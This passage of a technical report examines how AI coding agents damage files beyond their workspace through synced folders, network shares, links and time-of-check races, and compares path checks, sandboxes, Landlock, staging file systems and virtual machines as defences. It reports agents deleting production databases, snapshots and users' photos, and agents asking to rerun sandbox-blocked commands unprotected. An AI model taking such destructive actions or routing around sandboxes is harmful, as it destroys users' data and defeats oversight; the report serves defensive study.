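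The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. Ordinary users of a share normally can't, because deleting them takes an administrator's login on the server. In two cases involving cloud tools rather than mounted folders, agents deleted backups along with the live data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, used the hosting company's interface to delete a storage volume that also held the backups. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says the story ended well thanks to the host, Railway, but the customer's own safeguards had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots* describes a developer who let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems, with wide permissions.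 The agent's commands deleted both the database and the snapshots.

Snapshots on the same server don't survive a fire or a failed disk array, so a team also needs a copy elsewhere, under a login that the agent doesn't have. Somebody should regularly restore a few files from that copy to a spare folder and open them, because otherwise the team may not notice that the backup has stopped working until they need it.

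## Why path checks and sandboxes miss these effects

A folder on a laptop has no server to refuse an agent's requests, so the harness and the operating system have to refuse them, and most of their rules are about paths. Good path rules can keep an agent inside one folder, but they don't limit what a sync client or a server does with the changes the agent makes there.

### Where the 290 reports came from

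The best public evidence on how these guards perform is the study by Zhong and colleagues, which appeared at SOSP 2026, a leading conference on operating systems. It covers 290 reports: 205 GitHub issues, 31 reports from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

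The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The study's figures on harm are based on the 207 cases in the first two groups. The researchers defined the categories by reading 100 of the reports themselves. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and revised the definitions as they went.

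In 42% of cases, the harm was outside the project folder: 15% affected system files, 14% affected the user's other files, and 13% exposed secrets such as passwords. Among cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial). Users recovered easily in 31%, often with Git, and with a lot of work in the other 29%.

These percentages are shares of public complaints, which leave out the times an agent handled files correctly, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. The 40% may also be too high, because people who restore a file quickly have little reason to post about it, and a post written on the day of a loss won't include a later recovery.

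For remote effects, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known, but harm that nobody notices rarely gets reported. A colleague whose file vanishes from a network share may never learn that an agent deleted it. GitHub's users are also mostly developers, who tend to keep their work in Git, while office workers are more likely to keep theirs in a synced Documents folder.

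The study has no category for remote effects. Its scope labels separate the project, system files, user files and secrets, so the 110 legal documents presumably count as deleted user files, whether or not iCloud synced the deletion. A wiped D: drive gets the same label whether it was a local disk or a network share.

### The three guards

Zhong and colleagues trace causes across all 290 reports, and a report can have several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168, the harness to 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. In 147 reports, about half, at least one of the harness's guards failed or didn't apply. The table shows the three guards, and its last column adds up to more than 147 because some reports involve more than one guard.

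| Guard | What it examines | Main weakness | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on built-in tools | The path in a tool call | Shell commands don't go through these tools | 77 |
| Filters on shell commands | The text of the command | The text doesn't determine which files will change | 52 |
| Sandboxes | Each file operation by the command and the programs it starts | They block some legitimate work and leave the files inside them exposed | 41 |

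The harness runs its built-in tools itself, so it can check a path against its rules before touching the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule is a tool's name, optionally followed by a command or path in parentheses. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found very different defaults for built-in operations outside the project. Gemini CLI and Copilot blocked them, Claude Code prompted the user, and Cursor allowed them.

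A filter compares a shell command with a list of patterns. Copilot came with 122 rules, Codex with 120 and OpenCode with 10, while Cursor had none by default. A pattern for `rm` doesn't match a Python script that deletes files, and the text `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Anthropic has added a check to Claude Code for deletions of critical paths, such as `rm -rf ~`, which would erase the home folder. A hook, a program the user installs to review tool calls, can't approve such a command. But the check applies only if Claude Code recognizes the target, which is harder when a junction inside a project leads to the home folder.

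A person who approves commands sees the same text. In one test, Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file just outside the project. Codex asked for approval of a multi-line script with its own error handling. A user who read the whole script would find nothing in it about whether the file syncs with a cloud account.

Sandboxes are the strongest of the three because the operating system enforces them. According to a University of Vermont help page, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start, but not the built-in Read tool, which runs inside Claude Code and is restricted only by Claude Code's permission rules. A user who wants to keep an agent away from a folder therefore needs both the sandbox and permission rules.

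Many users have no sandbox. At the time of the comparison, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot left it off by default, and OpenCode had none. Codex and Cursor turned it on by default, but offered to rerun a failed command without it. Strict rules can also lead people to remove protection. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

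### When a name leads to a different object

A path check examines a name, but the operation acts on whatever that name leads to. In an example from a UT Austin lecture, an agent may use only `/repo`. It requests `/repo/exports/latest`, which passes a text check because it begins with `/repo`. But `latest` is a symbolic link to `/private/payroll`. The lecture's remedy is to resolve the path first, by following every link to the final location, and then check that location.

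Developers of agent tools have made this kind of mistake repeatedly, and four official notices of security flaws describe examples. The first two are about a file server program for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

- OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a link-following error in the MCP program, with fixes in versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes an error in how the same program compared the beginnings of paths, with a fix in version 2025.7.1.
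- GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a link-following error between Claude Code's sandboxed commands and its unsandboxed main program, with a fix in version 2.1.64.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes a link-following error in Cursor's check on where a file would be written, with a fix in version 3.0.

None of the notices describes a user who lost files, but they show that the error is easy to make, even for companies whose main product is an agent.

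Resolving the path helps, but only with symbolic links. If an administrator has used a bind mount to make `/srv/archive` appear at `/repo/data`, the resolved path is still `/repo/data`, because there is no link to follow. The same is true of a network share mounted at that folder. A hard link has no target to resolve either.

### When the target changes after the check

Even a correct path check can be out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose a harness finds that `build` is an ordinary folder in the project and asks the user to approve deleting everything inside it. In the 40 seconds before the user replies, a second agent replaces `build` with a link to a folder that several projects share. The user approves, and the command empties the shared folder. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

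The interval between checking a file and using it is very short when one program checks the file and opens it immediately. It can be much longer with an agent, because a person may have to approve the command, which may then run for a long time. The script that emptied the test mirror ran for 103 seconds, so even a perfect check at the start would have been that old when the last file was removed.

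A similar failure can happen by accident, as in entry R52 of Zhong and colleagues' list. Claude Code was supposed to empty a build folder with `rm -rf *`, where the asterisk stands for everything in the current folder. After the user interrupted it, the shell no longer had the right current folder and ran the command at the top of the project. The text of the command was the same in both places. In entry R31, a drive letter changed on a Windows computer, and Claude Code created settings folders outside the workspace.

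*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the documentation for a Linux security feature, warns that ordinary programs risk this sort of error when they try to control access to the kernel's resources. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ultimately determines what a path refers to. A separate program has to reproduce the kernel's logic, and it may get the answer wrong or get it too early.

This seems to matter more for deliberate attacks than for the accidents known so far. In the junction and cloud cases, the links and sync settings were apparently in place before the agent began.

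### Letting the kernel enforce the limit

The kernel has to look up the path anyway, so it can apply a rule during the lookup. Many agents don't use this. In all four open-source personal agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes input. An operating system separates the two so that a fault in an ordinary program doesn't disable the protection.

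On Linux, a program can use the system call `openat2`, available since version 5.6. The program names a starting folder and a path, and adds flags that restrict the lookup. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* lists several, of which three are useful here:

| Flag | The lookup fails if |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Any step leads outside the starting folder |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Any part of the path is a symbolic link |
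| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The path crosses into another mount, including a bind mount |

If the lookup succeeds, the program receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the opened file. It then reads and writes through that number without looking up the path again. Even if someone then replaces the folder with a link, the descriptor still refers to the file that the kernel checked. To delete a file safely, a program can open the file's folder this way and then have the kernel remove the file's name from that folder.

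The Linux man-pages warn that using the flags to refuse all links or all mounts can break working systems, because both are common. A project that uses pnpm, for example, would fail constantly. The larger limitation is that `openat2` restricts only the call that uses it. A harness can build it into its own file tools, but the ordinary `rm` command doesn't use it, and neither would most scripts that an agent writes.

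Landlock covers those programs as well. A process gives the kernel a set of rules and then restricts itself. The rules also bind every process it starts afterwards, and no process can remove them once they apply, so a Python script has the same limits as `rm`.

Suppose a harness starts a shell that may read and change files only in `/home/ana/project`, apart from reading the system's own programs. The shell runs `rm current/report.txt`, and `current` is a link to `/home/ana/archive`. The deletion goes as follows:

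1. The kernel follows the link and reaches the `archive` folder.
2. It looks for a rule that allows deletions in that folder or in a folder above it.
3. It finds none, so it refuses, and `rm` prints an error.

To create a rule, the harness opens the folder and passes its descriptor to the kernel. This ties the rule to the folder itself, so a misleading name has no effect. A late change has no effect either, because the kernel checks at the moment of the deletion.

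Landlock has separate permissions for writing to files, deleting files and deleting folders. Its first two versions couldn't prevent truncation, which empties a file while leaving its name in place. On an old kernel, a process without permission to write could still empty a file, and a sync client would upload the empty version.

A third tool is the mount namespace, which gives a group of processes its own list of mounts, and so its own tree of folders (Linux man-pages, *mount_namespaces(7)*). Bubblewrap and Docker use this to build a tree that contains only selected folders. If `archive` isn't among them, the processes can't reach it through the link in the example. Salaün objects that namespaces were not designed to control access and lack fine-grained restrictions. For instance, a namespace can make a folder read-only, but it can't allow edits while forbidding deletions.

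All these limits are hard to adjust during a job. A process under Landlock can tighten its rules but never loosen them, and Docker and Bubblewrap fix the directory tree at launch. Zhong and colleagues note that if an agent needs another folder partway through, the user has to restart it with new settings or run the command unprotected. They also found that some sandboxes blocked software tests, builds and GPU use.

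Kernel limits protect only what is outside the boundary, so they would not have helped in R52, where both folders belonged to the project. `openat2` and Landlock are Linux features, and the junction accidents happened on Windows. On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, Apple's system for restricting processes.

### When the right file has an effect elsewhere

Now suppose Ana's project is in her `Documents` folder, which syncs with a cloud account. The agent runs in a sandbox that lets it change files in the project and gives it no network access. It deletes `report.txt`, mistakenly treating it as unneeded. The file is in the project, so the kernel allows the deletion under the sandbox's rules. The sync client then passes the deletion on to Ana's account and her other devices, using its own network connection and her saved login.

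The file disappeared from Ana's phone even though every rule worked. The path led where it appeared to lead, and nothing changed between the check and the deletion.

The sandbox couldn't stop the sync client because it restricts only the agent's processes. A Landlock rule applies to the process that adopts it and to that process's later children, but the client had been running since Ana logged in, before the agent started. Ana also trusts and needs the client, which can't do its job without reading her files and contacting the provider. A monitor that recorded the agent's system calls would also miss the client's actions and log only one local deletion.

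An agent with no network access can also delete a file on a server if its sandbox includes a network share. When the agent deletes a file on an NFS share, the kernel's NFS client sends the request over a connection it set up for the mount. The agent's network rules don't cover that connection because they apply to connections that the agent's processes open. Salaün advises Landlock's users to choose which folders to allow "regardless of the underlying filesystem". This keeps the rules simple, but it means they apply to a server's folder just as they do to a local one.

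Path checks and sandboxes also miss downloads and disclosures, because the sync software does the fetching and uploading. Someone who has switched off the agent's network access could reasonably but wrongly assume that nothing the agent writes will leave the computer.

The table compares three kinds of limit on an agent that should stay inside one project. The middle column applies when the program uses all three flags and starts from the project folder.

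| Situation | Check of the path's text | `openat2` | Landlock rule for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the project leads to an outside folder | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Such a link replaces an ordinary folder after the check | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| The project contains a mounted network share | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| The whole project is on a network share | Allows | Allows | Allows |
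| The whole project is in a synced folder | Allows | Allows | Allows |

In the fourth row, the lookup starts on the share and never leaves it, so the kernel has no crossing to refuse. Linux developers have discussed a flag that would reject remote storage, but the current manual doesn't list one. Even that flag would probably not help in the last row, because a synced folder is on the local disk.

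Pirch and colleagues write that sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every effect must pass through something that can refuse it. Their examples of where this fails are an unrestricted shell, helper tools outside the sandbox, and unfiltered communication channels. They don't discuss sync clients, but a sync client is in practice a helper outside the sandbox, even though the user installed it for an unrelated purpose.

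Sandboxes can still prevent some remote effects, because the kernel can keep an agent out of a synced folder as reliably as out of any other. Blocking access to synced folders is a sensible rule for many coding jobs, but it doesn't suit jobs like the one Claude Cowork had with the legal documents, where the agent has to work on the synced files.

Whoever writes the rule also has to know which folders sync. Blocking `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive` would protect Ana's documents on a PC where OneDrive's backup is on. Blocking a folder called `OneDrive` on her Mac would leave her Documents folder open, even though iCloud syncs it under its usual name.

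## Containing the agent: staged changes and virtual machines

A sandbox can keep an agent inside one folder, but if that folder syncs, the agent's mistakes there still reach the cloud. Staging delays this by putting the agent's changes in a separate place and leaving the real files as they were until a person accepts the changes. YoloFS, a file system for agents built by Zhong and colleagues, works this way. A virtual machine contains the agent by giving it its own computer, made of software, but often connects that computer directly to one of the user's real folders.

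### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS sits on top of the computer's normal file system. Hooks in Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI pass each of the agent's commands to a program called `yolo`, which runs the command with YoloFS as its root folder. The command and any script it starts can then reach files only through YoloFS.

Three structures keep the agent's changes apart from the real files:

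- The file store is a folder with the contents of every file the agent has created or changed. YoloFS identifies each one by a number instead of a path.
- The override tree lists the paths where the agent's view differs from the real disk. Each path leads to a file in the store, to a real file somewhere else on the disk, or to nothing.
- The journal is a file to which YoloFS adds a record whenever an operation changes the override tree.

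If the agent reads a path that isn't in the override tree, it gets the real file. When it opens a real file for writing, YoloFS first copies the file into the store, and the agent edits the copy. Renaming a file changes only the tree, so a 20 GB video takes no longer to rename than a short note. OverlayFS, an older Linux tool that other developers have used to stage agents' changes, would copy the whole video.

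### One deletion, step by step

Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy a folder called `notes`, which contains `plan.txt` and `old.txt`. The agent runs `rm notes/plan.txt` by mistake:

1. `rm` makes its usual `unlink` call, and the kernel passes the call to YoloFS.
2. YoloFS marks `notes/plan.txt` as absent in the override tree. The real file stays on the disk.
3. YoloFS adds a deletion record to the journal, with the path and what the path led to before.
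4. `rm` finishes without printing anything. If the agent now lists `notes`, YoloFS combines the real folder with the override tree and shows only `old.txt`.
5. `yolo` takes a snapshot and tells the agent that the command deleted `plan.txt`.

The agent may recognize the mistake from that message and return to the snapshot taken before the command. If it doesn't, Ana sees the deletion when she reviews the session. She can abort, which discards the staged changes and leaves `plan.txt` in place, or commit, which makes `yolo` delete the real file. She can also leave everything staged and decide later. The agent can't commit or abort.

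A snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so taking one doesn't require copying the folder. When the agent next writes to a file it staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, `yolo` replays the relevant part of the journal and rebuilds the override tree as it was then. YoloFS keeps the later changes, so an agent that went back by mistake can restore them.

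Returning to a snapshot restores everything to that point. If the agent notices at its tenth command that its third deleted the wrong file, it has to go back to the state after the second and redo the good work it did after the third.

Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS also has access rules. A user can allow or deny all access to a path, make it read-only, or require approval for every access or only for writes. When an access needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

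### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage that a command's name didn't reveal. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine job, such as checking code for errors or clearing out build files, also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. In three projects, the agent could find the harmful step by reading one script. In five others, finding it meant following a chain of scripts, and in the last three it was in a compiled program supplied without source code.

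| Setup | Damaged the real files | Asked the user first | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 8 corrected by the agent, 3 left for the user to reject |
| Claude Code alone | 10 | 1 | None |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | None |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 2 in which the command didn't run |

Codex's result looks better than it is. Its sandbox blocked each command, but Codex then asked the user to let it run the command outside the sandbox. The request showed the command and not the damage it would do, so a user could easily have approved it.

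With YoloFS, Claude received a list of changed files after each command. The researchers didn't tell it to look for damage, but when a code checker deleted two files in one test, Claude found this "unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the previous snapshot.

In the three cases that Claude didn't correct, the changes seemed to be part of the task. An installer replaced two settings files, and a repair tool reset two others. In the third case, a deployment script copied the project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of deployment.

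That third case resembles the loss of the legal documents, when Cowork copied a folder and then deleted the originals. YoloFS would have kept the originals until the commit. But the list of changes would have shown 110 new files and 110 deleted ones, just as it would after a successful move by copying, so somebody would still have had to notice that the new files were empty.

An automated program, not real users, ran the test sessions and answered the agents' questions, so the results don't show how often a person would have rejected the three remaining changes. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is easy to spot in a short list. In a separate speed test, the researchers committed more than 100,000 files after building the Linux kernel, and few people would read a list that long to the end.

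None of the 11 tasks involved a remote effect. All the damage was to files in the project, where YoloFS could record it. The speed tests used Ext4 on a local solid-state disk, and the paper reports no tests on a synced folder or a network share.

### Fewer questions on routine jobs

To test whether staging made ordinary work slower or more annoying, the researchers also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, and others led out of it directly or through a symbolic link.

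Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, or about 45 times instead of 100 over the whole set. Codex also needed 0.4 interventions per task and completed every task, while Copilot needed 1.3 and Gemini CLI 2.2.

Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS did not prompt the user because the user could still reject any change. That seems a reasonable trade for a project in a synced folder, provided the user reviews the changes before committing.

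### Staging in a synced folder

Without tests on synced storage, we can only infer from YoloFS's design how it would behave there. It runs only on Linux, while the OneDrive and iCloud cases in earlier sections happened on Windows PCs and Macs. On Linux, a synced folder might belong to Dropbox, and some of what follows would apply only to a similar system for another operating system.

Until the agent's staged changes are committed, a sync client that watches the real folder has nothing to pass on. If the agent stages the deletion of 15,000 photos, all 15,000 are still in the real folder, on the owner's other devices and in the account. This is the main benefit of staging, because a review hours later can still prevent the deletion.

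However, the file store needs to be outside every synced folder. It is an ordinary folder in the underlying file system, so if it were inside a synced folder, the sync client could upload the agent's drafts, including any password the agent had written into one, before the user had accepted anything.

Staging doesn't prevent downloads. A read goes through to the real file, so reading a placeholder fetches its contents. Writing can be more expensive. Suppose an agent adds a title to a 2 GB video that exists only in the cloud:

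- Opening the video for writing makes the sync client download 2 GB.
- YoloFS copies the video into its store, which takes up another 2 GB.
- If the user aborts, YoloFS clears its copy, but the downloaded one stays on the disk until something removes it.

Deleting or renaming the same placeholder should download nothing, because YoloFS only changes its override tree. The user could also set a rule that triggers a prompt before any read in the synced folder. The prompt would show the path but not the size of the download.

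A commit applies every change at once. In the kernel test, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. At that rate, `yolo` could delete 15,000 photos from the real folder in about half a second, and the sync client would then start syncing the deletions. The review before the commit is the last good chance to stop them. After that, recovery depends on the provider's bin, just as it would without staging.

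Other people may also change the real files before the agent's versions are committed, especially during a long session. Committing the agent's older copy would then erase a colleague's edit, as it would on a network share. Ana might notice, because the review compares the staged files with the real ones and should show the colleague's new lines as deletions. But she would have to know that the agent hadn't removed them on purpose.

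Likewise, a network share's server should receive no request to delete a file until the commit, as long as YoloFS covers the folder where the share is mounted. Zhong and colleagues don't explain how YoloFS treats other mounts in the file tree, so anyone relying on this would need to test it first.

YoloFS stages only file operations, so if an agent runs a command that contacts a cloud service directly, such as `rclone delete`, the service acts on the request immediately. The researchers leave the handling of such interfaces to other tools.

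### Staging without a new file system

YoloFS includes a component that runs in the Linux kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that stages changes without a kernel component or administrator rights. A supervisor program intercepts the agent's file operations and redirects its writes to a separate folder. When the agent reads files, it sees that folder combined with the real one. This is copy-on-write, the same basic method that YoloFS uses. Sandlock also has a dry-run option that lets the user preview the result.

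The main difference is when someone decides what to do with the changes. In Sandlock, a rule can specify beforehand whether to commit the changes when a command ends, discard them, or keep them for inspection. Automatic commits are convenient for a script, but in a synced folder they would let a mistaken deletion sync as soon as the command finished. Keeping the changes, as YoloFS does, gives the user time to review them.

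Sandlock passed all ten checks of its protection that Wang and Zheng report. The checks cover forbidden files, network addresses and limits on memory and processes, but not discarding or committing staged changes. Sandlock can also use a separate file system called BranchFS for staging, but in tests by Zhong and colleagues, BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

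Sandlock can restrict the agent's network connections, but it can't take back a request it has allowed. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that it captures effects on files but not on the network, and they suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user's program commits the file changes. That would cover the agent's requests, but not those from a sync client running outside the sandbox.

### A shared folder in a virtual machine

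A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, the guest, on the user's computer, the host. The guest has its own kernel and its own disk, which is usually a large file on the host. If an agent deletes everything on that disk, the user can discard the virtual machine and start another.

But the agent also needs the user's files. Many virtual machines provide them by mounting a folder from the host inside the guest. SideKernel, which Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, built for coding agents on Macs, does this automatically with VirtioFS, a file-sharing system for virtual machines. If an agent deletes `report.txt` in the shared folder, this happens:

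1. The guest's kernel finds that the folder belongs to VirtioFS.
2. It sends a deletion request to the host.
3. The host's file-sharing software deletes `report.txt` from the real folder.
4. The host reports success, and `rm` finishes in the guest.

The shared folder gives the guest access to the host's own files, not copies, so every write changes the real file and every deletion removes it. A sync client on the host should detect these changes like any others. In tests by Prasakis, files that SideKernel created in the shared folder belonged to the Mac's user, so ownership would not distinguish them from files the user made.

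Change notifications are less reliable from host to guest. None of the five sandboxes that Prasakis managed to test passed the host's file-change notifications to the guest. If a sync client replaced a file with a newer version from another device, a program in the guest that was waiting for a notification would not receive one. An agent that had already read the old version could then overwrite the new one.

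### What SideKernel protects

Prasakis writes that the agent "may read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted directory". SideKernel protects the rest of the Mac and the files the user hasn't shared. But if the user starts it in a synced `Documents` folder, the agent has access to the folder that most needs protection.

The automatic mount is a deliberate compromise. A safer default might protect fewer files overall if it discouraged more people from isolating their agents. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently ran their agents in an isolated environment and 35 had never done so. Seven of the 33 current and former users of isolated environments complained that sharing files with the host was slow or difficult. The survey was informal, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the share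 of people who isolate their agents to be lower in general.

SideKernel protects the guest's system more than the user's documents. Each session starts a fresh virtual machine, and changes to its programs and settings disappear afterwards unless someone runs the `save` command. Changes in the shared folder stay, as they do with a container.

SideKernel also has a switch that cuts the guest's network access, except for the connection to Claude. Like a sandbox's network rules, the switch does not affect the host's sync client, which can still pass on deletions and fetch placeholders.

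Giving the guest a copy of the files avoids most of this. The table compares the arrangements for a file in a synced folder. Its entries are again inferred from how the arrangements work.

| Where the agent works | What `rm report.txt` does | When the deletion can sync |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the folder | Deletes the real file | Immediately |
| In the folder, through YoloFS | Hides the file from the agent | After the user commits |
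| In a virtual machine that shares the folder | Deletes the real file | Immediately |
| In a virtual machine with its own copy | Deletes the copy | Only if someone makes the original match the copy |

A separate copy takes time and disk space, and the user has to bring the results back. This is little trouble for a few documents but may be impractical for a 100 GB archive. If the archive consists of placeholders, making the copy also means downloading everything first.

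### Three designs for Cowork

Anthropic has changed where Cowork runs twice in 2026, so advice about it goes out of date quickly.

The first design ran both Claude's harness and its commands inside a Linux virtual machine, with the user's chosen folder mounted from the host. Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, defended this design in a Hacker News discussion in March. The virtual machine gave Claude its own computer to write software on, separate from the user's. It also spared people who can't judge a shell command from having to approve one.

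That reasoning is sound for damage to the operating system, but Cowork was apparently using this design when it deleted the family photos in February. The virtual machine could have worked perfectly without protecting the photos, because Cowork had access to their folder.

Anthropic then moved the harness out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described a version in June in which Claude's file tools worked directly on the user's computer, while shell commands and scripts still ran in the virtual machine. If a document was a placeholder, a file tool on the Mac might fetch it normally, while `cp` in the virtual machine failed to read it.

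The third design moves the work to Anthropic's servers. Cloud sessions began as a beta in July, and since 6 October all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says these customers can't switch back to local sessions, which remain for tasks they had already started and for some organizations. For people who want new tasks to run on their own computer, Anthropic recommends Claude Code.

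| Design | Where Claude's file tools work | Where shell commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | In a virtual machine, through a mounted folder | In the same virtual machine |
| June 2026, and local sessions today | On the user's computer | In a virtual machine on that computer |
| Cloud sessions | On the user's computer, through the desktop app | On Anthropic's servers |

In a cloud session, Claude fetches a copy of each file it needs from the folders the user has connected, so a script that deletes the copy on Anthropic's servers should not affect the original. If so, a stray `rm -rf` is less dangerous in a cloud session than in the shared folder.

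Claude can still change the real folder. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that requests for local files go through the desktop app, which checks each one against the user's permissions. Once the app writes or deletes a file in a synced folder, the sync client can pass on the change. Anthropic doesn't describe a staging area where the user could review such changes first.

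A loss may also be hard to investigate. Security software on the user's computer can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers, so it could record that a file disappeared but not which of Claude's commands caused it. Organizations can collect separate activity records from Cowork.

### Anthropic's current guidance

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* (as of November 2026) says that isolation determines where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Someone who uses a cloud session to protect their laptop also sends the local files that Claude opens to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic deletes those copies when the user deletes the session, subject to its retention rules.

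The guidance recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files. It doesn't mention sync clients, but following it can reduce remote effects if the user puts the working folder outside iCloud Drive, OneDrive and similar services. The user can then stage changes by hand, copying documents in for Claude to work on and copying the finished versions back after checking them. Connecting the whole `Documents` folder is quicker but gives up that protection.

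Cowork also asks for permission before it permanently deletes files, even when the user has turned off other approvals. This helps only if the user can tell which files Claude will delete. Davidov approved the deletion of temporary files and lost the family photos instead. A deletion rule may also fail to protect a good document if Claude overwrites it with the wrong text.

The user can approve other actions individually or leave them to an automated check. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that the check "can miss risky actions" and suggests manual approval for important files. Claude can also operate the user's apps by clicking on the screen, with no sandbox between it and what it clicks. That could include a cloud provider's website and its bin of deleted files.

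A version of Claude Desktop that companies run through third-party platforms handles network drives differently on Windows and Mac, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*. On Windows, only the user can connect a network drive. Claude's file tools can then change files on the drive, but its shell commands can't reach it, so Anthropic suggests copying files to a local folder before running a script on them. That protects the server from mistakes in the script. On a Mac, the program treats a mounted network share as a local folder.

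## Detecting that a path leads elsewhere

A harness can keep an agent out of synced folders and network shares only if it can identify them. Operating systems provide four tests the harness could run before a command. Each detects only some kinds of remote folder, and the most obvious one classifies a synced Documents folder as local.

### Four tests before a command runs

The harness should start by following every link in the path to its final location. On Linux and recent Macs, the `realpath` command does this. If `current` is a link to `Documents`, `realpath current/report.txt` prints the file's path in `Documents`, and the harness can use that path in the remaining tests. On Windows, a drive letter no longer identifies a single drive, because junctions and mount points can lead from one drive to another. *How can I tell whether a file is on a removable drive* (Raymond, 2016) gives a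 short program that has Windows trace a path through them to its actual volume.

The second test is the type of file system at that location. On Linux, the `statfs` system call returns a code for the type, and the manual page *statfs(2)* lists the codes. NFS has one, SMB has three, and the usual local formats have their own. FUSE has only one code, regardless of which program handles the requests. A common driver for Windows-formatted disks uses FUSE, so a USB drive on Ana's desk can have the same code as a folder on a remote server.

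The system's list of mounts, `/proc/self/mountinfo`, gives more detail. For an sshfs mount, the command `findmnt -T archive` might show the type `fuse.sshfs` and the source `ana@server:/archive`. The program that provides the mount can choose this wording, so it is a strong hint but not proof. If a file server has stopped responding, reading the list is also safer than calling `statfs`, because the list is already in the kernel's memory, whereas `statfs` may wait for the server.

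The harness should run this test outside any sandbox or virtual machine. In a sandbox that stages changes with OverlayFS, `statfs` returns the code for OverlayFS, whatever storage is underneath. In a Linux virtual machine, `statfs` returns the FUSE code for a folder shared through VirtioFS, whether or not it syncs on the host.

Macs have a flag called `MNT_LOCAL`, which the manual page *STATFS(2)* defines as "File system is stored locally". Windows has a function that returns a drive's type, such as fixed or remote. According to Microsoft's *GetDriveTypeA function (fileapi.h)*, if a program gives the function no path, it checks the drive that holds the program's current directory, which may be the wrong drive.

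A synced folder is on a local disk, so all these tests correctly classify its file system as local. The sync client is a separate program, and the file system has no record of what that program does with the files.

The Windows test can also be wrong about where data is stored. Raymond's example is a virtual disk whose data is in a file on a network server, which Windows treats as local. Conversely, Windows treats a share as remote even if the shared folder is on the same computer. According to rclone's *mount.md*, rclone usually presents a cloud account on Windows as an ordinary fixed disk. Users can mount it as a network drive instead, which would make the drive type accurate. The manual suggests doing this if programs freeze or fail.

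The third test is to look for placeholders. A program can check each file for the `SF_DATALESS` flag on a Mac or the recall attributes on Windows. In *Backing up dataless files*, Elliott says the Mac flag works well for finding placeholders and skipping them in bulk. One placeholder is good evidence that a folder syncs. But a folder without any may sync too, because files whose contents are on the disk don't have the flag.

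Checking the flag means asking for a file's details, which may make macOS download the dataless folders above it. The check was also less reliable before macOS Sonoma. In *Getting Ready for Dataless Files*, a developer reports that asking for the details of a file that was not on the disk produced a "no such file" error. At the time, iCloud replaced such documents with hidden stubs that had different names, which would explain the error. An agent that received this error could conclude that the document didn't exist and write a new one in its place.

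The fourth test is to look up which folders a sync client has registered with the system. According to Apple, a cloud provider on a Mac registers a set of files, and macOS then creates a top-level folder for them. Folders from companies such as Microsoft are normally in `~/Library/CloudStorage`. A list of such locations would miss a Documents folder that iCloud syncs at its usual path, so a program should also check the file property that marks items in iCloud. On Windows, the function `CfGetSyncRootInfoByPath` finds the registered sync folder that contains a given file. Linux has no common register, but Dropbox records its folder's location in `~/.dropbox/info.json`.

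Of the four tests, only this one can identify a synced folder when all its files are on the disk. It misses clients that don't register, such as Syncthing or a home-made script that copies files to a cloud service, and these can sync any folder the user chooses.

### The tests on one computer

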